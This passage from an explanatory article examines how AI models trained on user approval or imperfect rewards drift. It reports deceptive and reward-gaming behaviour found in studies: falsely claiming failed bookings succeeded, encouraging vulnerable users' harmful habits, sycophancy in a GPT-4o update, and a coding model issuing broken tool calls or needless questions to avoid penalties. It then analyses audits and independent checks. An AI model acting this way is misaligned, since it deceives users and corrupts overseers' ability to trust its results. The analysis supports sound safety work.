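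Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%, though progress stalled in the fourth and fifth rounds before resuming. The study covered 7,230 games in four weeks, including games with other versions of the method. In the last round, the researchers brought back the untrained model and it won 33%, so the rise wasn't simply due to people getting better at working with the model.

Several conditions were better than in Kongsilp's experiments. The players could see at once whether a selection was right, and had to correct mistakes to win. Of the selections that the reader labelled as good, more than 90% hadn't drawn a negative reaction. Each round also provided about 2,400 turns to learn from. The most successful version started again from the same base model every round and trained on all the data so far, so old lessons stayed in the training data and damage to the weights couldn't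 build up. One version that kept updating the same model got worse and began to produce invalid commands, but it also used a different training method, which Chen and colleagues suspect works poorly under repeated fine-tuning. They also warn that the successful model probably lost some of its other abilities, which they didn't test.

Other studies report gains with feedback that was reliable by design. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested their own company's memory system, which stores written rules from past cases and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On a difficult banking test, an open model called Mistral Large solved 6.4% of tasks per attempt without the memory. With the memory, it solved 10.3% when told after each attempt whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when also given the correct solution after failures. The test was short, with each task coming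 up only four times. The paper treats a customer's confirmation that the problem is solved as a real-world equivalent of the success signal, but the customers in τ²-bench often gave that confirmation after failures.

*MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested memory systems on 11 datasets with simulated feedback, ranging from written criticism to clicks on a "copy" button. Systems with memory mostly did better than the same model without it, but no advanced system consistently beat a simple search through past conversations. Performance also fluctuated considerably as feedback accumulated. On tasks with a known answer, the simulator compared the system's output with that answer before reacting. The benchmark therefore measures how well systems use informed feedback, and gives little evidence of what they would learn from users who can't tell whether an answer is right.

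Kongsilp suggests relying less on what users say and more on what they do, since a customer who gives up politely still doesn't buy anything. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, did something similar with logs from the retailer JD.com. They rewarded an agent for giving a high rank to the product a customer eventually bought, then trained it on customers' complaints and added requirements. They discarded reactions in which a customer changed the subject or gave up, treating them as uninformative, much as the third reader does. The training improved recommendations, but a purchase shows only what the customer chose. If the shoes don't fit, that shows up only later, when the customer returns them.

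## Assistants trained on users' approval

Kongsilp's judges erred by misreading attempts that the shopping model happened to produce. Reinforcement learning also searches for outputs that score well, so if the score has a rare flaw, training tends to find it and make the outputs that exploit it more common.

Suppose that 1% of an assistant's replies contain a trick that always earns the top score, while users approve of 70% of its other replies. If the assistant retrains on every approved reply, as in the 70/80 model, the trick appears in 4% of replies after four rounds. If it instead writes four replies to each request and retrains only on the one with the highest score, a reply with the trick is selected whenever at least one of the four contains it. Each round therefore raises the trick's share from *p* to 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. Over four rounds, the share rises from 1% to 4%, 15%, 47% and then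 92%.

Developers usually slow this process by penalising large changes to the model and by adding other rewards. It is hard to predict which habits will still spread, and researchers mostly argue about this qualitatively. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

### An experiment with simulated users

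Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when it is trained to maximize a user's approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that had already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users in four settings.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned |
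|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking help | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success, or discourage the booking |
| Action advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Reveals an opinion while asking | To agree, however extreme the opinion |

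Each round of training had four steps.

1. The current model replied to a sample of openings, drawn from about 128,000.
2. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The software treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training made the first group of replies more likely and the second group less likely.

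The researchers repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits user feedback because it doesn't need two rated replies to the same request.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit asked for reassurance about taking medication from work and selling it to pay for gambling. The trained model called the plan "clever" and suggested watching the inventory so that nobody would notice. In the booking setting, users couldn't see the tool's error message and tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned it. They gave good ratings when the model claimed that the booking had succeeded, because they rated it before finding out that the booking had failed.

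Williams and colleagues call this feedback gaming, meaning behaviour that wins favourable feedback without deserving it. An earlier version of their training method, which only imitated the best-rated conversations, produced similar results, but more slowly and less reliably. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

The settings were artificial in ways that rewarded gaming. The booking tool always failed, and users in the action-advice setting who took the harmful action enjoyed it. The experiment therefore shows that gaming can emerge from ordinary training on approval, but it does not measure how often real users would reward it.

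### Finding the few users who reward bad advice

In the first version of the therapy setting, every user rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues then made most users prefer honest advice, so that only a vulnerable minority still rewarded encouragement. The model saw a short profile of each user, which described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

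A rough calculation shows why a small minority is enough. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable and reward encouragement, while the rest punish it equally strongly. Encouraging a randomly chosen user would be punished 98% of the time. But suppose a certain phrase appears in the profiles of 90% of vulnerable users and 1% of the others. Among 10,000 users, 180 vulnerable users and 98 others have the phrase, so encouraging everyone who has it is rewarded about 65% of the time. Training then favours encouragement for fewer than 3% of users and changes nothing for the other 97%.

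The model could learn to target vulnerable users even from a cue unrelated to vulnerability. In another test, half the users were vulnerable, and the profiles differed only in favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the vulnerable users faster than it had with descriptions of gullibility, possibly because the word "gullible" made it more careful. When the opening messages contained no clue, the model relied on how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

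Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Such tricks still exist. In a study that Williams and colleagues cite, models learned to mislead human raters about factual and coding questions.

Standard safety tests mostly failed to detect the harmful behaviour. After training, the models often scored about the same as before on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained models scored no differently from the original model. The tests didn't include the cues that set off the harmful behaviour. A developer could find the behaviour by inspecting conversations like those used in training, but outside testers rarely have access to them.

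Williams and colleagues also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. The behaviour in their simulations resembles what those chatbots wrote, but this doesn't establish that training on feedback caused the chatbots to write it.

### Why the safeguards sometimes backfired

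The researchers first tried adding ordinary safety data to every round of training. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it improved the model's scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard was working.

The researchers then used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried a plain instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale. In a fourth version, they used the harmful conversations as bad examples in training instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version was consistently best.

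In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. But training still rewarded good ratings, so the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Like the false claims, this avoided the bad ratings that came from admitting an error, and the judge often didn't recognise it as harmful.

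In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations. The model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained, probably because the ratings kept favouring replies that leaned toward encouragement.

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports similar problems when a small language model provided the reward. The trained models learned to write very long replies, repeat details of the conversation and ask needless clarifying questions. Better filters and a reward based on length prevented some of these tricks but led to others. The tricks worked less well on Claude 4.5 Opus, a much stronger model. However, the researchers never used Claude to provide the reward during training, so the result doesn't show whether training would have found tricks that work on Claude.

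Reading the model's reasoning may not help either. Williams and colleagues let a model trained in the therapy setting write out private reasoning before it replied, which it hadn't done in training. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even when this meant misreading the user's situation. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but someone monitoring it would have found mostly expressions of concern for users, along with frequent willingness to deceive them for their supposed benefit.

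### Evidence from newer models

Sycophancy has persisted through several generations of models. Gubailovsky's report in the Russian magazine TechInsider describes a Stanford study of weaknesses that earlier papers had found in language models. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after the first paper about them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Three had worsened, including the tendency to agree with users.

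Sycophancy may have a cause other than users' approval. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, from the raw model to the finished release. Raw models rarely abandoned a stated answer because a user objected, but every version with further training did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers as often as uncertain ones. This suggests that the behavior comes from the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, which includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences.

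*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments on public policy, finance and health with real participants in the United States, Britain and India. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative methods and whether those methods change people's beliefs and decisions. Such tests could detect manipulation that older sycophancy tests miss, but a model that manipulates only 2% of users might still pass if few participants belong to that group.

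None of these studies trains a newer model on live users' approval. The best evidence on that comes from companies that have done it.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta's experiment with heart reactions is unusually informative because Han and colleagues compared three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts during training. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

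| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts were rare, so the 28% increase meant only about 28 more per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score came from a separate model trained on expert annotators' preferences. Safety scores also fell.

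Goodbyes increased because people often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model learned to say goodbye even though the farewell didn't cause the satisfaction. When one user typed gibberish, the chatbot with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye, and it did so again each time the user typed more. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

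The chatbot's tone changed most, becoming more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where a warmer tone may be a real improvement. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later, but this may be because they already liked it.

Han and colleagues found that people gave hearts to factual answers they thought were correct, and that the model trained to predict hearts was bad at telling factual answers from false ones. The model also sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because users rarely react well to them. Removing some of these examples from its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

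The same model predicted users' reactions very well. Across ten earlier chatbots that Meta hadn't trained directly for hearts, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in how often users actually gave hearts. Han and colleagues recommend combining the score with checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety, since on its own it would mainly favour a positive tone. A developer could easily mistake its accurate predictions for proof that it measures quality well.

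The researchers limited the gaming by giving hearts a lower weight, and found no repeated goodbyes in the version with a weight of 0.1. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness. A reply that ended a conversation for no reason would then get no reward for predicted hearts, however affectionate it was.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI later explained that the update had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

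OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the influence of the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To see how this can happen, suppose an agreeable but misleading reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main reward and 2 points higher on the reward from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings reward 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.4 points. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeable reply wins by 0.2. Each reply's scores on the two rewards stay the same, but the change in weights makes training favor the agreeable reply.

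Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's automatic tests of skills and behaviour. A small number of ChatGPT users then tried it, and their ratings, preferences and usage suggested they liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it.

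The company had to choose between the users' favourable reactions and the testers' unease, and it released the update. But the user trial wasn't an independent check on the new reward. If training on users' approval has made a model more agreeable, users in a trial will probably approve of it too.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored the model over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that it wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

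This was one faulty release, not a series of updates that each built on the last, so it doesn't show how far a model would drift if nobody intervened. It does show that a company can see positive user reactions and approve a model that it regrets within days. The earlier trial failed to reveal the problem, but user feedback was among the signals that revealed it after the full release, so the loop didn't hide it for long.

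OpenAI announced several changes to its release process:

- Problems with honesty, reliability or personality can now block a release, even if user trials look good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the process.
- Judgements from people who spend time with the model count for more.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.

The first three give OpenAI reasons to reject a model that its users like, but it didn't promise to stop learning from ratings. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret bad advice, but not when they never learn that the advice was bad. Long-term goals can also reward a system for changing its users, as the simulated recommenders did.

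OpenAI was still working on the problem in October 2026, when the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus reported in *Egy korszak véget ér* that the company was putting more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when there was good reason to.

### Coding assistants that learn from programmers

Programmers can run the code they receive, so they have a better chance of spotting failures than people asking for personal advice. Several companies train on programmers' reactions. Augment Code reports that learning from developers' behaviour improved its code-completion model about as much as doubling the model's size or its training data. Cognition turns an overall measure of user behaviour into a reward for each attempt.

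But the choice of measure can be a problem even for code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally designed its Copilot assistant for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub began to also track how many accepted characters stayed in the code. An early version trained with reinforcement learning had the opposite fault, producing long suggestions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments. It also checks whether suggested code builds and passes tests.

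An assistant can also raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the makers of the code editor Cursor deliberately trained their autocomplete model to do this. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion has an expected reward of

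0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before while seeing far fewer bad ones. This was probably a real improvement, because unwanted suggestions interrupt people's work.

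Composer, Cursor's model for larger coding tasks, showed how the same incentive can go wrong. Each training cycle takes five hours, so the data come from nearly the same version of the model that the training updates. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported modest gains in live comparisons. Programmers at work kept Composer's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and its responses were 10.3% faster.

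Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to issue broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which must follow a set format, and Cursor's software originally discarded any example with an invalid call. If Composer tried a hard task properly and failed, training made that approach less likely, but a broken call had no effect on training. Broken calls therefore became relatively more likely on those tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

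The second trick Composer learned was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. This trick was harder to recognise because programmers often want such questions when a request is ambiguous. But the reward didn't penalise asking too many, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply.

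Such a change can raise the share of edits that users keep even though the assistant does less useful work. Suppose that an assistant handles 60 routine requests, where users keep 90% of its edits, and 40 risky ones, where they keep half. Users keep 74 of its 100 edits, or 74%. If it asks a question instead of editing in 30 of the risky cases, they keep 59 of its 70 edits, or 84%. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through its own monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it.

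Models can learn such habits without any user feedback. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a main stage of training on simulated coding tasks, with rewards for correct and concise code. During this stage, the model started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the command line instead of its other tools. Cursor watched for such habits and added rewards to discourage them.

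Cursor has since become part of SpaceX, and its users' data are no longer used only to train Composer. Cursor says the training data for Grok 4.5, a general model built with SpaceXAI, included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how developers work with coding agents.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat, because every step from recording behaviour to calculating the reward may contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with when the users are real. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object if it doesn't work. Each attempted cheat therefore becomes in effect a bug report that developers can use to improve the training.

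Training on real users has some advantages over training in simulation. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, says that a model can sometimes tell it is in a simulation and try tricks there. A real user also knows things that no simulation contains, such as what the program is for. If Composer breaks a feature that the user needs, the user will probably undo the edit or complain.

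This argument depends on users noticing the failure. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how Cursor judges changes to the software around its models. It measures how much of the agent's code remains after fixed periods, and it has a language model read users' replies for signs of success or failure. A pasted error report counts as a sign of failure, and moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success. This works well for code that crashes. But if the code runs and contains a security hole, the user will also keep it and move on.

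Users also have to dislike the changes they notice, and Meta's users didn't object enough to affect the results. They could see that the chatbot had become more effusive and said goodbye more often, and they gave the most heavily trained version 28% more heart reactions. Han and colleagues found the problem by reading replies and counting the word "bye". In the small trial of the GPT-4o update, users' reactions likewise favoured the more sycophantic model.

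Users' unhappiness can correct an assistant only if it affects the reward. In both of Cursor's cases, the reward failed to capture what users wanted, and their reactions alone didn't fix it. In the first, the software discarded the examples that contained the failures. In the second, unnecessary questions may well have annoyed programmers, but the reward kept favouring those questions until Cursor's staff intervened.

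A late bug report may also be hard to use. Composer normally receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, which is soon enough to catch a crash. But if a fault takes 30 days to appear, a company that updates its model every five hours will have released 144 versions by then. Someone must connect the complaint to the original edit. Later versions may also have learned the same mistake from users who hadn't noticed it.

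Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Users should then notice more easily when a program doesn't work. But a user who returns to thousands of lines of new code is more likely to try the program than to read all the code, and could easily miss a fault that appears only under unusual conditions.

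## What makes a check independent of the loop

If users often miss a system's mistakes, its developer needs another way to find out whether the system is still right. An independent check is evidence of correctness that the system can improve only by being correct. For the travel assistant, the airline's records of missed connections come close. Users may thank the assistant for a reassuring answer, but the reassurance won't keep them from missing a connection. The number of complaints in the chat is a poor check because the assistant can lower it just by sounding more convincing.

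### Why the training record is not enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that drift cannot in general be detected from the data a system already collects, though using that data would take less work than collecting more. They studied reinforcement learning with an automatic checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Their proof compares a world where everything the checker accepts is correct with a world where some of it is wrong. The checker gives the same rewards in both worlds, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. An alarm based on that record must therefore go off in both worlds or in neither.

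The same reasoning applies to users' reactions. Suppose the logs show that people thank the travel assistant for 80% of its reassuring answers and 70% of its warnings. The logs would look the same whether the reassurance was usually right or usually wrong. Training makes reassurance more common either way, which is an improvement if it was usually right and drift if it was usually wrong. Someone who knows how long it takes to change planes at that airport could tell which is true, but that knowledge comes from outside the logs. Moya and colleagues likewise limit their result to methods that use only the training record.

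### Six possible checks

Drift becomes self-confirming when implicit feedback favours some wrong outputs, updates based on that feedback make those outputs more common, later data contain little evidence against them, and staff judge progress by the same feedback. The table shows which of these conditions each check can remove.

| Check | What it changes | How the system can still influence it | Main cost |
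|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Staff no longer judge progress only by reactions | By staying accurate on the tested tasks and drifting on others | Writing tests and replacing outdated ones |
| Frozen judge of outputs | The signal favours fewer wrong outputs, if the judge is accurate | By exploiting what the judge overlooks | Little per output, but the judge's errors persist |
| Random outputs with verified outcomes | Later data reveal errors, and staff can see them; with enough checks, the signal stops favouring wrong outputs | By misleading the people who check | Skilled work on every checked output |
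| Delayed consequences, such as returns or reverted code | Later data reveal some errors | By affecting whether users notice a fault and act on it | Waiting, and linking each outcome to an output |
| Surveys of considered satisfaction | Staff see more than immediate reactions | By changing what users believe or want | Users' time, and bias from people who don't answer |
| Limit on movement from a reference version | Updates can make wrong outputs only somewhat more common | By drifting as far as the limit allows | Less room for improvement |

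A fixed test set is easy to reuse, but small losses can go unnoticed. If a developer released a new version every five hours, as Cursor can, but compared each one only with the previous version and ignored losses of half a point, the system's score could fall ten points in about four days. Comparing every version with the same earlier version would reveal the decline.

Freezing a judge prevents training from changing it, but doesn't make it right. Kongsilp's frozen reader stayed equally accurate throughout, yet it accepted failures whenever customers were sincerely happy with them. *TenetBench* (2026), a test of how well language models follow Russian professional codes of ethics, describes another drawback. Its developers froze the judge before collecting human labels so that the labels couldn't influence it, which meant that any error in the judge's instructions would last until the end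 of the study.

A system can also learn to get around a checker that never changes. In an experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker rejected every answer written in English. One model, Qwen, learned to answer in Chinese, and another, OLMo, learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled the language-detection software.

Delayed consequences are most useful when they depend on whether the output worked. People return shoes that don't fit, and programmers revert code that crashes. Return visits to a chatbot are weaker evidence, because users may come back for its pleasant tone as well as its usefulness.

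Surveys have a similar problem if they ask only about satisfaction. A traveller can judge an answer much better the day after the flight than a minute after reading it. "Did you catch your connection?" is also a better question than "Were you happy with the answer?", because flattery has less effect on the reply.

Limiting how far a system can move from a reference version provides no evidence that its outputs are correct. Developers usually measure the distance with the KL divergence, *K*, which compares the probabilities that two versions assign to the same outputs. Moya and colleagues show that the share of wrong outputs can differ between the versions by at most √(*K*/2). If *K* is 0.02 and the reference version is wrong 30% of the time, the system must be wrong between 20% and 40% of the time. The limit therefore restricts improvement as much as drift. The limit also works only if the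 reference stays the same, because resetting it at every release allows more drift each time.

### How many outputs to verify

Random checks can do more than reveal drift, because the system can also learn from their results. In the 70/80 model, suppose that staff verify a random share *v* of outputs in each round. The system keeps every verified output that is correct and none that is wrong, and relies on users' reactions for the rest. It then keeps these shares of its correct and wrong outputs:

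correct: *v* + 0.7(1 − *v*)

wrong: 0.8(1 − *v*)

Drift reverses when the first share is larger than the second. This happens when *v* > 0.1(1 − *v*), or *v* > 1/11, so staff would have to verify about 9% of outputs. The earlier figure of one in eight was for checks that only removed wrong outputs. Fewer checks are enough here because the system also learns from verified correct outputs that users didn't like.

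More generally, if users react favourably to a share *a* of correct outputs and a larger share *b* of wrong ones, drift reverses when

*v* > (*b* − *a*) / (1 + *b* − *a*)

The threshold is sharp, but checking slightly below it still slows the drift. After 20 rounds, 62% of outputs are wrong with no checks, 27% if staff verify 5% of outputs, 8% if they verify 10%, and less than 0.1% if they verify 25%.

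The share of outputs that must be verified to reverse the drift depends on the difference between the two rates of favourable reactions, whereas the speed of unchecked drift depends on their ratio. Rates of 7% and 8% produce the same drift as 70% and 80%, but at the lower rates, verifying 1% of outputs is enough to reverse it. This is because verified outputs make up a much larger part of the training data when favourable reactions are rare.

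*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) reports a matching result for reinforcement learning. In its model, the direction of learning depends only on the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. For the 70/80 users, this gap is −0.1. If perfect checks replace a random share *v* of their reactions, the gap becomes *v* − 0.1(1 − *v*), which is positive when *v* is above 1/11, the same threshold as before.

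Researchers tested the prediction by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and randomly corrupting the test results it learned from. The model solved about 12.8% of problems before training.

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
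| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

A small negative gap was enough to ruin the model. Rad and colleagues also show that, in their equations, a penalty for moving away from a reference version prevents total collapse but can't make a misleading signal useful. The model still settles at a point where it makes more errors than the reference, and the weaker the penalty, the more errors it makes.

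The 9% figure assumes a single kind of wrong output. If there are several, *b* should be the favourable rate for the most pleasing kind. Averaging over all wrong outputs could make checks look unnecessary, as in the earlier example with nine plain mistakes for every pleasing one.

Verifying 9% of outputs also takes a lot of work, about 91,000 checks a day for a service that produces a million outputs a day. The service could count each verified lesson ten times, which would lower the threshold to about 1%, but any mistakes by the checkers would then also count ten times.

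Checking only some answers also saves work. *JURY-RL* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by formally verifying only the answer that most of the model's attempts produced. Accuracy levelled off at around 72%, the same as when it verified the two or three most common answers. An assistant that often gets the same question could similarly have its most common answer checked, though its rarer answers would go unchecked.

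### Predictable checks and shared blind spots

Suppose the travel company can get records from only one airline, which accounts for half of all questions, and staff verify every answer about that airline. The assistant soon gets those answers right. For the other airlines, it still learns only from thanks, and 62% of those answers are wrong after 20 rounds. Overall, 31% of answers are then wrong, even though staff check half of all answers and find no errors.

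This can happen without the assistant knowing about the checks, because training rewards different answers to questions that mention different airlines. A more capable model might also recognise the checks themselves. Federico Cassano said in Sequoia Capital's interview that models sometimes recognise simulations in this way. The safest approach is to wait until the system has produced its outputs, then choose which ones to check at random from all requests.

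Random selection doesn't help if the checkers make the same mistakes as the users. Suppose that checkers wrongly approve a share *e* of the pleasing wrong outputs they see. The threshold becomes

(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *e* + *b* − *a*)

With the 70/80 rates, staff must verify 17% of outputs if they miss half of these mistakes, and 50% if they miss nine in ten. If they miss all of them, no amount of checking reverses the drift. Missed mistakes also make the results look better than they are. If half of the outputs were wrong and staff missed nine in ten of the mistakes, they would report that 95% were correct.

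Training can make this problem worse. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) examined how well three language models judged answers from other models at different stages of training. Wrong answers became harder to judge after the models producing them were trained on preferences. On a set of school mathematics problems, the judges' score for one group of wrong answers from the model Tulu 3.1 fell from 0.717 to 0.602. A developer who measured the judges' accuracy only at the start would therefore overestimate it later.

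Random errors by checkers do less harm than a bias they share. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a coding model reached a peak score of 0.869 with a checker that was wrong 30% of the time in each direction, compared with 0.892 when the checker was wrong 5% of the time. These were single runs, so small differences mean little. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that randomly reversing up to 30% of the true labels didn't change the direction of the updates. Rewards that consistently favoured one kind of response, such as confident answers, did measurably worse than the true labels. A company should therefore worry more about checkers who all trust a confident tone than about checkers who make scattered mistakes.

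### Experiments that added verified outcomes

Moya and colleagues tested random audits on a small language model. The model had to replace six digits according to given rules and write out a 12-digit answer, but the automatic checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for its last two digits, so copying the hint always satisfied the checker. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the checker rejected.

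Over 20 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The researchers then repeated the training while auditing randomly chosen accepted answers. They used the audits to estimate which changes to the model would make accepted errors more common, and adjusted each update to oppose those changes without slowing the rise in acceptance.

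The share of final answers that were correct was 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when only a quarter were. Each run produced only 320 answers, so auditing a quarter of the accepted ones took at most about 80 checks.

The method gives each audited answer extra weight to make up for the unaudited ones, as search engines do with clicks on results that few people see. If audits are very rare, the weights become large and the corrections unreliable. The task also had exact answers, and an automatic checker replaced users. In a separate simulation, the researchers audited a fixed set of answers, and many accepted errors remained unless the set was large enough, in which case almost none did.

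*When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and was trained on examples it had apparently got wrong. In many of these examples, the label was wrong instead. The author checked 100 and found wrong labels in 37. Training on the examples without verifying them lowered the model's accuracy on a separate test from 87.4% to 80.8%. A version trained on verified examples scored 11.6 points higher than the unverified one.

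Companies that learn from users have mostly combined reactions with other rewards or tests, which is a weaker safeguard. Han and colleagues used a helpfulness reward alongside heart reactions, but helpfulness still fell by 16%, and the reward predicted annotators' preferences instead of verifying facts. Jackson and colleagues test each version of Composer before release, but the gains they report from live use don't include any measure of whether the code was correct.

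### Why a user trial can't reveal the drift

Companies often compare versions with an A/B test, which randomly gives users either the old version or the new one so that the two groups are comparable. If they score the test by users' reactions, they learn which version earns better reactions, which is also what training was meant to improve.

In the 70/80 model, the version after 20 rounds would beat the original in a trial by 76% to 71%, although 62% of the later version's outputs are wrong. Adding users to the trial would only make the company more confident in choosing it. In Meta's trial of the chatbot most strongly optimised for hearts, a gain in hearts as large as the one observed would arise by chance only about four times in a billion, yet this version kept saying goodbye for no reason. OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update had the same weakness.

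An A/B test can be independent if the company scores it differently, for example by having staff verify a random sample of outputs from both versions without knowing which version produced each one.

The company could then track drift by plotting each version's favourable rate on the horizontal axis and its audited correctness on the vertical axis. Later points lie above and to the right of earlier ones if the system is improving, and below and to the right if it is drifting. The table shows the path for the earlier example, which started with 90 correct outputs, nine plain mistakes and one pleasing mistake.

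| Rounds of retraining | Favourable rate | Audited correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 90% |
| 2 | 70% | 98% |
| 10 | 70% | 96% |
| 20 | 71% | 86% |
| 30 | 74% | 62% |

The points first rise steeply as the plain mistakes disappear, then fall while the favourable rate keeps growing. Moya and colleagues found the same shape in a simulation where 30% of accepted answers were wrong at first. When 10% were wrong at first, correctness and reward both rose throughout, and when half were wrong, correctness fell from the start.

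Measuring drift this way takes far fewer checks than reversing it. With 400 random checks per version, a measured correctness of 90% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, however many outputs the service produces. In the basic 70/80 model, correctness falls to 82% by round five, while the favourable rate rises by less than one point. A sample of 400 would probably detect that fall in correctness.

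The sample should come from all requests, including those where the assistant asked a question or did nothing. Otherwise the assistant could raise its score by avoiding difficult work, as Composer once did. Checkers should occasionally re-examine old outputs without knowing their age. If their verdicts on the same outputs have changed, a trend in the plot may reflect a change in the checkers rather than in the system.

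### Whose standard counts

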